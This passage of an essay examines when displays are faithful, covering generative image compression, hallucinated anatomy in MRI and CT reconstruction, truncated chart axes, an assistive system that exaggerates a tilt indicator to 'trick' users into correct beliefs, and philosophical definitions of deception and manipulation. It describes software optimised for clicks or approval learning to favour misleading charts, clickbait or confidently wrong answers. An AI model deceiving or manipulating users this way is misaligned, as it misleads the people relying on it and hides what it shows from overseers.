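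Hilgard and colleagues' method rewards correct decisions, whereas PICO is meant to reproduce what users would have done with the original image, including their mistakes. If shoppers take a sporty but cheap car for an expensive one, a compressed image that preserves the error scores well. For most of the tasks, Reddy and colleagues trained PICO without observing how users responded to the originals. They used the labels that came with the digit and face datasets, and for car prices they labelled makes such as Ferrari and Porsche unaffordable and vans affordable. Only the colour survey used people's answers to the original photographs.

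#### Faithful for whom

A description of PICO's output as "faithful" has to name both the user and the task. The portrait with real glasses and an invented face is good enough for someone who only has to check whether the eyes are covered, but not for a border guard who has to compare the face with a passport. A car with the right colour and the wrong body is good enough for a dealer who is counting colours, but not for a buyer.

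| Display | Recoverable | Nothing invented | Proportional | Decision-sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan file as a barcode | Yes, with a scanner | Yes | No | Not for a person reading it |
| Bar for average pay of $4,000 | No | Yes | Yes | Not if the trend matters |
| Bars for 52 and 56 from a baseline of 50, with the values printed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for picking the larger |
| PICO portrait with real glasses and an invented face | No | No | Doesn't apply | For checking glasses, not for identifying anyone |

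It also matters whether the user knows which details are filler. A viewer can see that a heavily compressed JPEG is missing information. At zero bits, PICO shows a random realistic image unrelated to the original. Reddy and colleagues consider this a graceful way to fail, because a badly distorted picture would make the task hard even to attempt. But a user can't tell such an image from an informative one, and may answer confidently when she should ask for a better picture. Showing several versions side by side would help, since the filler would vary while the transmitted features stayed the same.

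### Invented detail in scans

Ordinary office equipment has produced the same kind of error. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox machines changed numbers in the documents they scanned. One scanned building plan showed the same area for three rooms of different sizes. To save space, the machines stored one copy of symbols that looked alike and reused it, so a 6 could turn into an 8. The wrong digits were as crisp as the right ones, so nothing on the page showed which digits had changed.

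The stakes are higher in medical imaging, where reconstruction software that uses machine learning can add or remove anatomy. A complete magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan would take several hours, according to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), so hospitals spend only minutes taking fewer measurements, and software reconstructs the image from them. In one published example, the software added a fold to the image of a brain, and in another it removed the evidence of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

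*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls these additive and subtractive hallucinations. Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, shrank an abdominal CT image to a quarter of its resolution and had a neural network enlarge it again. The enlarged image showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one, and a plaque-like spot that wasn't in the original. Doctors can usually recognise the streaks that a metal implant leaves on a scan, but the second loop of bowel looked like normal anatomy and became obvious only in a careful comparison with the original.

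Standard quality scores average over the whole image, so a small false structure hardly affects them. Kc and colleagues compare the reconstruction with a fully sampled reference one small patch at a time, and separately at each level of detail. They expect the broad shapes to agree in almost any case and the finest detail to differ because of noise, so they look for disagreement at the levels in between. Experts can set the threshold by marking known hallucinations, and a stricter threshold catches more false structures but also raises more false alarms. The method needs a full scan for comparison, so it can help a regulator assess a product but can't check the image of a patient who had only the short scan.

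Some details barely change a scanner's measurements, so no software can recover them from those measurements. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers pasted a detail from one brain scan into another and calculated what the MRI scanner would have measured. The measurements were nearly the same with and without the detail. From either set, the reconstruction network produced an image that generally resembled the brain without the detail. If the detail had been real, the network would have hallucinated its absence. The pasted images may not have been realistic, so the experiment doesn't show how often real features are lost from patients' scans this way.

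This case exposes a difficulty with non-fabrication as a standard. The input is a set of measurements that fits two different brains almost equally well, so a sharp image of either brain goes beyond the input. Software that stayed strictly within the measurements would have to mark the region as uncertain, giving the doctor a less tidy picture.

### Faithful to the model, or to the person

Some displays describe the model's reasoning instead of the case. Suppose a loan officer reads on the screen that the model recommended refusal because the applicant has held her job for only four months. The display is faithful to the data if she has held the job for four months, but it is unfaithful to the model if the model actually based its recommendation on her postcode.

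Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that people often confuse. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Li and Yin's altered explanations were plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers shouldn't use people's opinions of an explanation to measure its faithfulness, because people can't see the model's reasoning and tend to favour whatever sounds sensible. They also prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since a simplified account of a complex model will rarely match it completely.

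The input itself may describe the person badly. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Representation Fidelity*, give the example of a bank that asks how long applicants have been in their current job. The answer may predict repayment well for most people and still be a poor guide to someone who has just moved to a better position. A chart could reproduce her file perfectly and pass on the problem. (Saharan, Oliver and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Fidelity in Didactic Visualization*, use a similar phrase for something else, the many ways in which a teaching picture can depict its subject.)

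Elstner and Potthast propose checking the file against a description the applicant writes. The description may add something the file lacks, leave something out, or contradict it. They consider omissions the least important, since the bank already has that information. In their worked example, the file of a 21-year-old woman records a loan for "furniture/equipment", less than a year in her job and an overdrawn account. In the matching letter, she explains that she wants office equipment for a part-time bookkeeping business, recently started work as a civil servant, and is overdrawn by 175 marks because she paid for a language course.

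They count 25 additions and clarifications in that letter. Despite the name "representation fidelity", a higher count means a worse match between file and letter. No particular count marks a file as good enough, because an applicant can always write more about herself. The letters are synthetic. Language models wrote 30,000 of them from 1,000 real credit records, with instructions to invent plausible details, so researchers can use the collection to develop the method but not to measure how often banks misdescribe real applicants.

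## True displays that mislead and altered displays that inform

Accurate charts often leave people with false beliefs. There is also some evidence, though much weaker, that people can judge a situation better from a reading that software has deliberately changed. A designer therefore can't tell whether a display is misleading just by comparing it with its input, and also needs to ask what users come to believe.

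### Cut-off axes

Many charts contain no wrong numbers but mislead because their vertical axis starts above zero. The writer Darrell Huff, quoted in *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019), remarked of one such chart that "nothing has been falsified—except the impression that it gives". The paper also reproduces a Fox News bar chart in which one tax rate is 1.13 times another but its bar is six times as tall. Readers can still get both rates from the labels.

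In *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, Long and Kay (2024) credit Pandey and colleagues (2015) with the first experiments on deceptive charts. Pandey and colleagues counted a chart as deceptive if it may create a belief that differs from its actual message, so even a chart with no false content can be deceptive. They found that people rated the difference between two bars as greater when the axis did not start at zero.

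Correll and colleagues extended this work in three online experiments. In the first, 40 people each rated 48 simple charts from 1 to 5 for how different the values were or how quickly they were changing. The charts' axes started at 0, 25 or 50 percent. Ratings rose as more of the axis was cut off, and starting it at 25 percent instead of zero added 0.36 points on average. The effect was about the same for line charts as for bar charts, although many chart design guides allow a cut-off axis for lines and forbid it for bars.

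Misreading the numbers does not explain the effect. In the third experiment, 25 people typed the values of the first and last bars before rating the change. They estimated its size as accurately with a cut-off axis as with a full one, but still rated it as more severe when the axis was cut off.

It is hard to call such a rating a false belief, because there is no right answer to whether a rise of 12.5 percent is "somewhat" or "extremely" quick. For this reason, Correll and colleagues reject a strict division between honest and dishonest charts. They reproduce a chart of global temperature, tweeted by the magazine *National Review*, whose axis starts at 0°F and makes the warming almost invisible. Whoever sets the axis decides how large a change looks, even if the axis starts at zero. To show that a cut-off axis produces false beliefs, an experimenter has to ask a question with a right answer.

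#### A disputed null result

Driessen, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *Misleading graphs in context*, asked such a question and reported that the axis made no difference. They told 247 people in the United States about the "Bluebeak", an invented bird living in Denmark, and showed them a line chart of its growing numbers. The true increase was about 16 percent. On average, people estimated 19 percent when they saw a full axis and 29 percent when they saw a cut-off axis.

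In a simple statistical model, the cut-off axis raised estimates by about 9 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. The effect was no longer significant when Driessen and colleagues added each person's score on a four-question graph literacy test to the model and let the effect of the axis vary with that score. They concluded that people may be less susceptible to misleading charts than experts had thought.

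Their figures don't support this conclusion. When the model lets the effect vary with the score, its main figure for the axis, 5.68 points, applies only to someone who scored zero. Each point scored adds 1.96 to the effect, and the average score was about 1.7. For an average participant, the fuller model therefore gives 5.68 + 1.96 × 1.7, or about 9 points, the same as the simple model. The added terms made the estimate for someone who scored zero very uncertain, but they did not make the effect disappear.

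The experiment shows that the accompanying story can matter much more than the axis. Participants rated how good or bad the situation was on a five-point scale. Those who read that the bird was endangered rated the situation 1.86 points higher than those who read that it was an invasive pest, whereas the cut-off axis added only 0.25 points in the simple model.

The more recent *ChartAttack* (2026) is mainly about language models that draw misleading charts on request, but it also tested human readers. Participants answered questions about charts, and the odds of a correct answer were 0.266 times as high for people who saw misleading versions. If readers of sound charts answered 80 percent of the questions correctly, for example, readers of misleading ones would answer about 52 percent correctly. Readers did particularly badly with charts that had two vertical axes on different scales. The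 result for cut-off axes was inconclusive, with an odds ratio of 1.114 and a 95 percent interval from 0.241 to 5.147, which includes both serious harm and a large benefit.

#### Which questions a cut-off axis affects

A cut-off axis can be harmless for one question and misleading for another. Suppose one bank branch increases its monthly loan approvals from 60 to 75, a rise of 25 percent, while another goes from 50 to 60, a rise of 20 percent. On a chart that starts at zero, the bars grow by the same percentages. If the axis starts at 40, the first branch's bars are 20 and 35 units tall, a rise of 75 percent, and the second's are 10 and 20 units tall, a rise of 100 percent, so the slower-growing branch looks like the faster one. But a reader who compares only the absolute increases, 15 approvals and 10 approvals, still ranks the branches correctly.

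Long and Kay calculate where the order of the growth rates flips. If one pair of bars has values A₁ and A₂ and the other has B₁ and B₂, the bars become misleading once the axis starts above

t = (B₁A₂ − A₁B₂) ÷ [(A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)]

For the two branches, t = (50 × 75 − 60 × 60) ÷ (15 − 10) = 30. An axis that starts at 20 exaggerates both growth rates but keeps them in the right order. For some pairs of bars, no starting point can reverse the order.

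Long and Kay analysed 122 people's answers to questions about charts of monthly profits. When participants compared gaps, a cut-off axis made no detectable difference. When they compared percentage changes, an axis that started above the flip point lowered their chance of a correct answer by about 12.5 percentage points, while a milder cut did no detectable harm. Long and Kay told participants exactly what to compare and gave them practice with feedback, so the harm could well be greater for someone who only glances at a chart.

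### Whether warnings help

People remain susceptible to cut-off axes even after they learn how the trick works. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which 83.5 percent of participants perceived larger differences when the axis was cut off. A warning just before the rating reduced the exaggeration but did not remove it. Graph literacy scores did not predict how strongly the trick worked on an individual. Doctoral students were susceptible too, and those in quantitative fields had only a slight advantage over those in the humanities, which appeared when nobody had warned them.

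Designers sometimes build a warning into a cut-off chart by drawing a visible break in the axis and the bars, or by fading the bars out at the bottom to suggest that they continue below the frame. Correll and colleagues tested both designs on 32 people in their second experiment. Neither led to significantly lower ratings than an ordinary cut-off chart. The overall comparison was borderline significant (p = 0.05), so a small benefit remains possible, but the evidence is too weak for designers to rely on it.

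A correction may do more to change how people describe a chart than how they see it. *Debunking misleading graphs effectively* reports that many vocationally educated young adults, when discussing a set of graphs, noticed the cut-off axis but treated it as a given. After a correction, many more called it misleading, often with a feeling of triumph. Recognizing the deception does not necessarily make the bars look any closer in height, and Correll and colleagues suggest that people judge the size of an effect by eye even when they know the numbers.

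### Selection and framing

A chart can also mislead when its axis and the rest of its design are sound. Suppose a branch's default rate was 8 percent in January, rose to 16 percent in May and fell to 14 percent in July. A chart that begins in May, with the caption "Defaults are falling", contains nothing false. But a manager who sees only this chart may believe the branch has had a good year, even though its default rate has risen by three-quarters since January.

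*Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) uses the term *reasoning misleaders* for such cases, citing Lisnic and colleagues (2023). A reasoning misleader follows the rules of chart design and misleads only when paired with a particular claim. The paper leaves these cases out of its collection of misleading charts, which covers 12 kinds of design fault, such as inverted axes and distorting 3D effects.

Charts of this kind circulated widely during the pandemic. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (Nadib, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work by Lisnic and colleagues, which documented charts that spread misinformation about COVID-19 through selected data, convenient comparisons and captions. Such charts are easy to produce because public websites let anyone choose a country and a range of dates and share the result.

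A warning about the axis wouldn't help here, because the axis isn't the problem. Nadib and colleagues tested a remedy they call a *guardrail*, which adds a few comparison lines that the person making the chart did not choose. For example, a chart of one country's COVID-19 cases might also show five other countries. In a preregistered experiment (they published their plan before collecting data), 500 people looked at persuasive charts about COVID-19 or share prices and estimated how the highlighted country or company ranked among the rest. They ranked it more accurately with guardrails than without. Lines chosen to represent the spread of the data worked best for this purpose, but randomly chosen lines also did better than the researchers expected.

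Guardrails also made people trust the charts more. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that guardrails encouraged scepticism, so the effect on attitudes isn't settled. Greater trust is good if readers have enough context to judge the chart, but harmful if they extend it to a misleading caption. The ranking question has a right answer, so it is better evidence than the trust rating.

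### Averages drawn as bars

Readers can also infer more about the range of likely outcomes than a correct chart shows. In medicine, researchers often use a bar to show an average, such as the average recovery time after an operation. If patients take 10 days on average, the bar runs from 0 to 10. If recovery times are spread evenly on either side of the average, a recovery of 8 days is as likely as one of 12, but only the 8-day recovery falls inside the bar.

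Okan, Garcia-Retamero and colleagues (2018) describe a *within-the-bar bias*, a tendency to think that values inside a bar are more likely than values outside the bar that are equally far from the average. They report that this bias can cause systematic errors in judgment and decision-making, and they studied it in three experiments in the medical domain. The bar's top edge marks the average, but the filled area beneath it looks like the range of likely results. A patient with this bias might book too little time off work after seeing a bar chart of the average recovery time, even though the average is correct.

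### Correcting the user's perception

If a designer knows that a user will make errors like these, she can change the display so that the user still misreads it but reaches the correct conclusion. An accuracy rule would forbid this remedy.

In *Assisted Perception* (2020), Reddy, Levine and Dragan, who later developed PICO, built a system around this idea called Assistive State Estimation (ASE). It is meant for people who misjudge a situation in a consistent way, such as a remote operator who steers by a delayed video feed. Reddy and colleagues describe trying to "trick" the person into a correct estimate. Hilgard and colleagues trained their loan displays to produce correct decisions, whereas ASE chooses displays that should produce correct beliefs and leaves the decision to the user.

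#### How ASE chooses a display

The software holds a belief about the state of the world, written b, in the form of probabilities. It also predicts the belief a user would form from each display it could show, written b̂. It then shows the display that brings the two closest together:

choose the display that minimises D(b ‖ b̂) = Σ b(s) × log [b(s) ÷ b̂(s)]

The sum runs over all possible states, s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when the two match and large when the user gives little probability to a state that is likely according to the software's probabilities.

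Suppose a phone guides a blind woman around a four-room flat by naming one object in front of her at a time. The camera shows that she is in the kitchen. Every room has a chair, so if the phone says "chair", she still gives each room a probability of 1/4, and the divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The word "oven" reduces the divergence to zero if she knows that only the kitchen has one, but leaves it at 2 bits if she doesn't know which room the oven is in. The best object to name depends on what she knows as well as on where she is.

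#### How ASE learns what a user perceives

Nobody can observe a user's beliefs directly, so ASE infers them from her actions:

1. The software records what a user sees and does while she performs a task.
2. Afterwards, she reveals what she was trying to do, such as which place she wanted to reach.
3. The software works out a near-optimal way to do that task.
4. It searches for a way of perceiving the displays that would make her recorded actions sensible.

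In symbols, the software assumes that

P(action | displays) = Σ π(action | s) × b̂(s | displays)

where π is the near-optimal way of acting in each state, and the sum again runs over all states. It then adjusts the parameters of b̂ until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. If a spacecraft leans sharply and its pilot barely responds, for instance, the software will infer that she thought it was almost level.

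This inference depends on people acting well on what they believe. Slow fingers or a wish to save fuel could produce the same behaviour, but the software would attribute it to faulty perception. The user has to reveal her goal only during the attempts the software learns from. After that, ASE can choose displays without knowing her goal, because it aims only to give her an accurate belief about the state.

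### Four tests of ASE

Twelve people, 11 of them men, tried ASE in four tasks. In the table, F is the size of the difference between conditions relative to ordinary variation, and p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the assistance had no effect.

| Task | What ASE did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a handwritten digit from one row of pixels at a time | Chose which row to show next | 74.2 percent correct, against 71.7 percent with random rows (p < .01) |
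| Steer a car in a video game with a delayed picture | Replaced outdated frames with predictions of the current one | Better driving scores: F(1,11) = 41.01, p < .001 |
| Find a goal on a grid from descriptions of nearby objects | Chose which object to describe | Reached the goal faster: F(1,11) = 18.02, p < .01 |
| Keep a lunar lander level in a video game | Exaggerated the tilt shown on an indicator | Less tilt: F(1,11) = 6.30, p < .05 |

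Only some of these results are relevant to whether false content can inform. In the digit and grid tasks, ASE selected true information, as a good summary does. In the car task, it showed invented frames, but these were closer to the car's real position than the outdated frames they replaced. It replaced a correct reading with a less accurate one only in the lander task.

The lander game had an indicator that normally matched the craft's angle. Reddy and colleagues suspected that players underestimated small tilts and so corrected them too late. The researchers made the body of the craft hard to see, fitted a curve for each player relating the indicator's angle to the angle the player seemed to perceive, and inverted the curve to calculate what the indicator should show. The new indicator leaned further than the craft did, by an amount that varied by player. Players then kept the craft more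 level, and their agreement that they could tell when it was tilted rose from 5.67 to 6.33 on a seven-point scale.

Every participant flew ten times without help and then ten times with it, because the software needed the early flights to learn from. Practice could explain some of the gain. Reddy and colleagues reply that performance was roughly constant during the unassisted flights and improved sharply once the help began, which makes practice unlikely to explain the whole gain. But the sample was small, and the lander result is the weakest of the four by p-value.

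#### What the players believed

Reddy and colleagues did not measure the players' beliefs, and they acknowledge that something other than more accurate beliefs may have caused the improvement. For example, a player who sees an exaggerated tilt might believe that the craft leans further than it does, and so correct it earlier and land more safely. The players felt they could tell when the craft was tilted, but this is consistent with both accurate perception and an exaggerated sense of the tilt. Asking them to state the angle during the flight would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

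In simulations, where the researchers could read users' beliefs directly, ASE made those beliefs more accurate. Simulated users navigated a house while hearing about one object at a time. The reported log scores convert to a typical probability of about 49 percent for the user's true position with ASE, compared with 18 percent without it. But the software had an exact model of how these users formed beliefs, and it helped them by choosing informative landmarks, without showing them anything false. The simulation therefore supports the general method more than it does the exaggerated tilt indicator.

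### A dial that shows 16.7 degrees for 10

Suppose a pilot always perceives 60 percent of the tilt on a dial, and the software models this correctly. When the craft leans by 10 degrees, an accurate dial leads her to believe the tilt is 6 degrees. The software therefore divides the true angle by 0.6 and shows about 16.7 degrees. She perceives 60 percent of that, which is the true tilt of 10 degrees.

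Suppose she gets better at reading the dial and perceives 80 percent of what it shows, or that a colleague with no bias glances at it.

| Reader | Belief from an accurate dial | Belief from the altered dial |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot who perceives 60 percent | 6° | 10° |
| The same pilot at 80 percent | 8° | 13.3° |
| Colleague who perceives 100 percent | 10° | 16.7° |

Once the pilot has improved to 80 percent, the altered dial is worse for her than an accurate one, with an error of 3.3 degrees instead of 2. The altered dial helps only while she perceives less than 75 percent. At 75 percent, both dials leave her with an error of 2.5 degrees, since she would believe 7.5 degrees from the accurate dial and 12.5 from the altered one.

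The altered dial exaggerates small differences, much like the bars that start at 50. This misleads someone who already judges such differences correctly, but it may give a more accurate impression to someone who underestimates them.

### The argument for corrective distortion

A defender of the altered dial could argue that it is more honest than an accurate one:

1. A display is honest with a user if it leads her to a true belief about what it shows.
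2. A dial set to 10 degrees would lead this pilot to believe that the tilt is 6 degrees.
3. A dial set to 16.7 degrees leads her to believe that it is 10.
4. The tilt is 10 degrees.
5. Therefore the altered dial is honest with her, and the accurate dial would not be.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them or show that they hold only in narrow conditions.

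The second and third premises are predictions about what the pilot will believe, and the software could get them wrong. She might read the dial perfectly but correct the craft late to save fuel. ASE would treat her delay as a failure to see the tilt and display an exaggerated angle. She would then burn fuel to fix a tilt that she wrongly believes is 16.7 degrees, and anyone looking only at the craft's angle would count this as a success. A designer can reduce this risk by asking pilots what angle they perceive instead of inferring it from their actions.

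**Adaptation.** The same premises may also stop being true over time. Reddy and colleagues assume that users keep forming beliefs in the same way after the assistance begins, although they say that adaptation tends to improve performance in practice. ASE can also retrain its model after each attempt. For the pilot who has reached 80 percent, an updated dial would show 12.5 degrees, and she would judge the tilt correctly again. Until the software is retrained, however, the dial misleads her. If she instead notices that the dial exaggerates and begins to discount it, she will again underestimate the tilt, and the software may respond by exaggerating further.

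This shows only that the dial does not mislead this pilot. A co-pilot or instructor looking at the same dial would be wrong about the angle by 6.7 degrees. Separate screens or personal headsets would solve this, but the two pilots would then see different angles and might argue about which was right. They would also have trouble if she read the angle aloud. The correction relies on her underestimating a needle's lean, and she would presumably read a printed "16.7" without that error.

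An investigator who watches a recording of the screen after a crash would conclude that the craft had tilted by 16.7 degrees and that the pilot had reacted too weakly. If the system keeps only the true angle, the investigator can't tell what the pilot saw. The system has to store the true angle, the displayed angle and the version of the user model that connected them.

The first premise covers only beliefs about the craft. The pilot probably also believes that the dial points to the real angle, and the alteration makes this belief false. That may not matter to her if she only wants to stay level, but she needs a true belief about the dial if she wants to learn to fly craft without the correction or check whether a sensor is faulty. A defender of the altered dial could reply that every display relies on some convention, and that an exaggerated needle deceives nobody who knows about it. But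 the pilot would then have to be told, and it is a further question whether her agreement would make the altered dial acceptable.

Some of these objections concern the false number more than the exaggerated movement. A designer could make the needle swing 16.7 degrees for a true tilt of 10 and print "10" on the scale at that point. The display would then exaggerate small tilts, but a colleague or an investigator could read the correct value from the label. At a glance, the needle would still give an unbiased colleague too strong an impression, much as a cut-off axis does even with correct labels. Reddy and colleagues did not compare their indicator with a dial of this kind, so it is unclear whether the players needed a false reading or just a more noticeable one.

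### Benevolent deception

Interface designers have long deceived users in small ways for their benefit. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Adar, Tan and Teevan, 2013) defines benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. One of its examples is a 1960s telephone exchange that sometimes connected callers to a wrong number when its equipment failed. Callers assumed they had misdialled, so they hung up and tried again, and they kept trusting the telephone system.

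The exchange and the altered dial both give the user something false, but they are meant to produce different kinds of belief. The caller remains confident because she has a false belief about what went wrong. The altered dial is meant to give the pilot a true belief about the tilt. She may also have a false belief about how the dial works, but that helps the designer only if the correction would fail once she knew.

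A practical way to tell the two apart is therefore to explain the alteration and see whether it still works. If callers learned that the exchange hid its faults, they would stop blaming themselves for wrong numbers. But a pilot who knows that her dial exaggerates might still notice small tilts sooner, just as the chart readers in Yang and colleagues' studies still saw larger differences after they had learned how a cut-off axis works.

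## Misleading, deceptive and manipulative displays

Somebody designed the telephone exchange to hide its faults from callers. Software that picks displays by trial and error can also hide things without anyone deciding it should. It is unclear whether "deception" is the right word in that case.

A display is *misleading* if it tends to leave users with false beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it to. It is *deceptive* if it misleads because the false belief served a goal of the system or its owner. It is *manipulative* if it influences a choice by bypassing or exploiting the user's judgment. Philosophers dispute the exact condition for manipulation, and it isn't obvious what counts as a machine's goal.

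### The traditional definition of deception

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The deceiver has to succeed, but doesn't have to say anything false. One of the entry's examples is Bill Clinton's statement "There is no improper relationship", which he intended people to take to mean that there had never been one. A chart of falling default rates that begins in May could deceive a branch manager in the same way if its maker chose that month to make her think the year had gone well.

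The requirement of intention excludes accidents. In another of the entry's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him, although a minority allow that people can deceive by accident.

The requirement that the deceiver know the truth is more doubtful. Suppose Michael doesn't know whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is in fact dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition counts this as deception, because it requires only that the deceiver not believe what he gets the other person to believe. This definition suits software better than the traditional one, since a program that selects charts may have no information about whether they give a true impression.

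### Displays that software selects

Suppose a news site charts monthly loan defaults, which rose from 52 to 56. Its software tests two versions of the chart on 1,000 readers each, one with an axis that starts at zero and one with an axis that starts at 50. The first gets 20 clicks and the second gets 30, so the software shows everyone the second from then on. Many readers conclude that defaults have soared, though nobody at the site ever thought about the axis.

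*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several places to look for an intention in such a case: the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the aims of the person using it, or foreseeable effects. Relying on foreseeable effects would make the case resemble negligence, where people are at fault for harm they should have expected, even if they didn't want it. The site's managers could have foreseen that a contest for clicks would favour alarming charts. This helps to assign blame, but it doesn't show whether the false belief helped the chart to win or was only a by-product.

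In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) approach that question through the system's incentives. A system has an incentive to influence a belief if there is a causal path from its choices, through the belief, to its reward. For the news site, the path would run from the chart to the belief that defaults have soared, and then to the click. A system with too little data or training may never act on an incentive, so they add a separate condition, intent. A system meets this condition if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. Carroll and colleagues stress that meeting the condition implies nothing about whether the system has a mind and doesn't excuse its designers. They admit that researchers have no agreed way to measure intent.

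Ward and colleagues (2023) define belief, intention and deception in terms of an agent's behaviour alone. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains their test of intention with a game. A player who is usually strong but occasionally weak can defend or retreat, and an opponent then decides whether to attack. An honest player would retreat when weak, but the opponent attacks only players who retreat, so the best policy is to defend every time. To test whether the player intends to prevent the attack, we suppose that the opponent would never attack, whatever the player did. The player would then be content to retreat when weak, so preventing the attack was the reason for the bluff and counts as intended.

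We can apply the same test to the chart by supposing that every reader already believed that defaults had soared. If the two versions would then get equally many clicks, the false belief explains the cut-off chart's success, and the chart is deceptive in this functional sense even though nobody chose to deceive. If the cut-off chart would still get 30 clicks to the other's 20, perhaps because steeper bars attract attention, the false belief is a side effect and the chart is merely misleading.

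A plotting program that starts every axis just below the lowest value fails any such test. It would draw the same axis however readers reacted, so it isn't using their beliefs to reach a goal.

#### How selection favours misleading displays

The news site's software chose between only two charts, and a larger search can make the problem worse. Suppose software generates 100 designs, ten of them misleading, and keeps the ten that get the most clicks. If six of the misleading designs and four of the other 90 are kept, the share of misleading designs rises from 10 percent to 60 percent. This can happen without anyone preferring a misleading chart or measuring what viewers believe, as long as misleading designs get more clicks on average.

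Carroll and colleagues think that social media systems tuned for engagement may have learned to favour angry posts and clickbait. Companies have had to introduce explicit measures to push such content down their feeds, which suggests that the systems were promoting it, though supply and demand probably also explains some of its spread. Training a language model on people's approval carries a similar risk. The model might learn to sound authoritative because raters approve of confident answers, including some that are wrong.

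### What makes an influence manipulative

Some influence seems manipulative even when it creates no false belief. Suppose a surgeon wants a patient to agree to an operation, and tells her that 90 percent of patients survive it because he knows that "10 percent die" would put her off. Both statements describe the same risk, so she may believe the same facts either way, but he has steered her decision by something other than those facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) uses a similar case and reports that philosophers have not agreed on whether it is manipulation. A screen that framed the risk this way would raise the same issue.

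Carroll and colleagues describe four features that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They do not offer a single definition, and each feature causes problems. If the definition leaves out intent, a system that showed someone a harmful chart once, while trying out designs at random, would count as manipulating her. Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about what a reader's beliefs would or should have been without a recommender system. They think covertness is probably required, but they can't say what the person must be unaware of. It could be how the system makes its choices, how its designers trained it, or that it exists at all.

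#### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in it. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so by trying to work out what was affecting her. Deception is one way to manipulate someone, but a manipulator can also play on desires, emotions or mental shortcuts. In their view, some designed influences aren't manipulative, such as a nutrition label, which works openly and helps people to think. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level, however, plausibly manipulates its customers, though perhaps for a good enough reason.

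The best counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden is a guilt trip, which Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice's father doesn't want her to visit New York, so he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. In a digital case that Klenk adds, Zaire, an expert in online marketing, starts to see advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

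Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases someone tried to hide the influence and failed. They say that, strictly speaking, manipulation succeeds only if the target remains unaware of it. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices. On the hidden-influence account, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride hasn't manipulated her if she notices, even though he would have done exactly the same to a less observant buyer. Requiring only an *attempt* to hide the influence would avoid this objection, but it still wouldn't cover Janice's father if he didn't try to hide anything. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, instead treat covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation.

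#### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own account, someone manipulates another person if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something, and chooses his method without caring whether it reveals any reasons she may have for doing so. Janice's father would have used guilt whether or not it revealed anything useful to her about New York. Klenk first called this "careless" influence. He now calls it indifference because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" wrongly suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan meticulously.

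This account is broad. Klenk says it includes parents who distract a small child instead of reasoning with him, and officials who design forms so that people pick the better option. It also seems to include a candidate who dresses up for a job interview, since a smart suit on one day reveals very little about what she is like to work with. Klenk accepts such results because he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. But a neutral definition doesn't resolve the original worry, because we still have to decide which cases of manipulation are objectionable.

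#### Exploitation of weakness

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The second condition covers the case of Janice, whose father relies on her readiness to feel guilty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, joining two conditions with "or" doesn't explain what they have in common.

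A case that Klenk cites against the hidden-influence view also poses a problem for Rudinow. Japanese propagandists in the Second World War promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. Those soldiers knew the promise was false, but the propagandists hoped white soldiers wouldn't realize that they knew. Even soldiers who weren't racist could then reasonably worry that some racist comrades would expect defections. The resulting distrust led the army to withdraw African American units. No individual soldier had to reason badly for the scheme to work, though a defender of Rudinow could say that the propagandists exploited a weakness of the army as a whole.

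Massimo Renzo's 2025 account, which the encyclopedia discusses, fits this case better. He argues that manipulators use a person's ability to reason instead of bypassing it. They intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On this view, someone could manipulate a loan officer into correctly refusing a loan. It is hard to say which reasons count, since what is best for the officer, best for the bank and morally right may differ.

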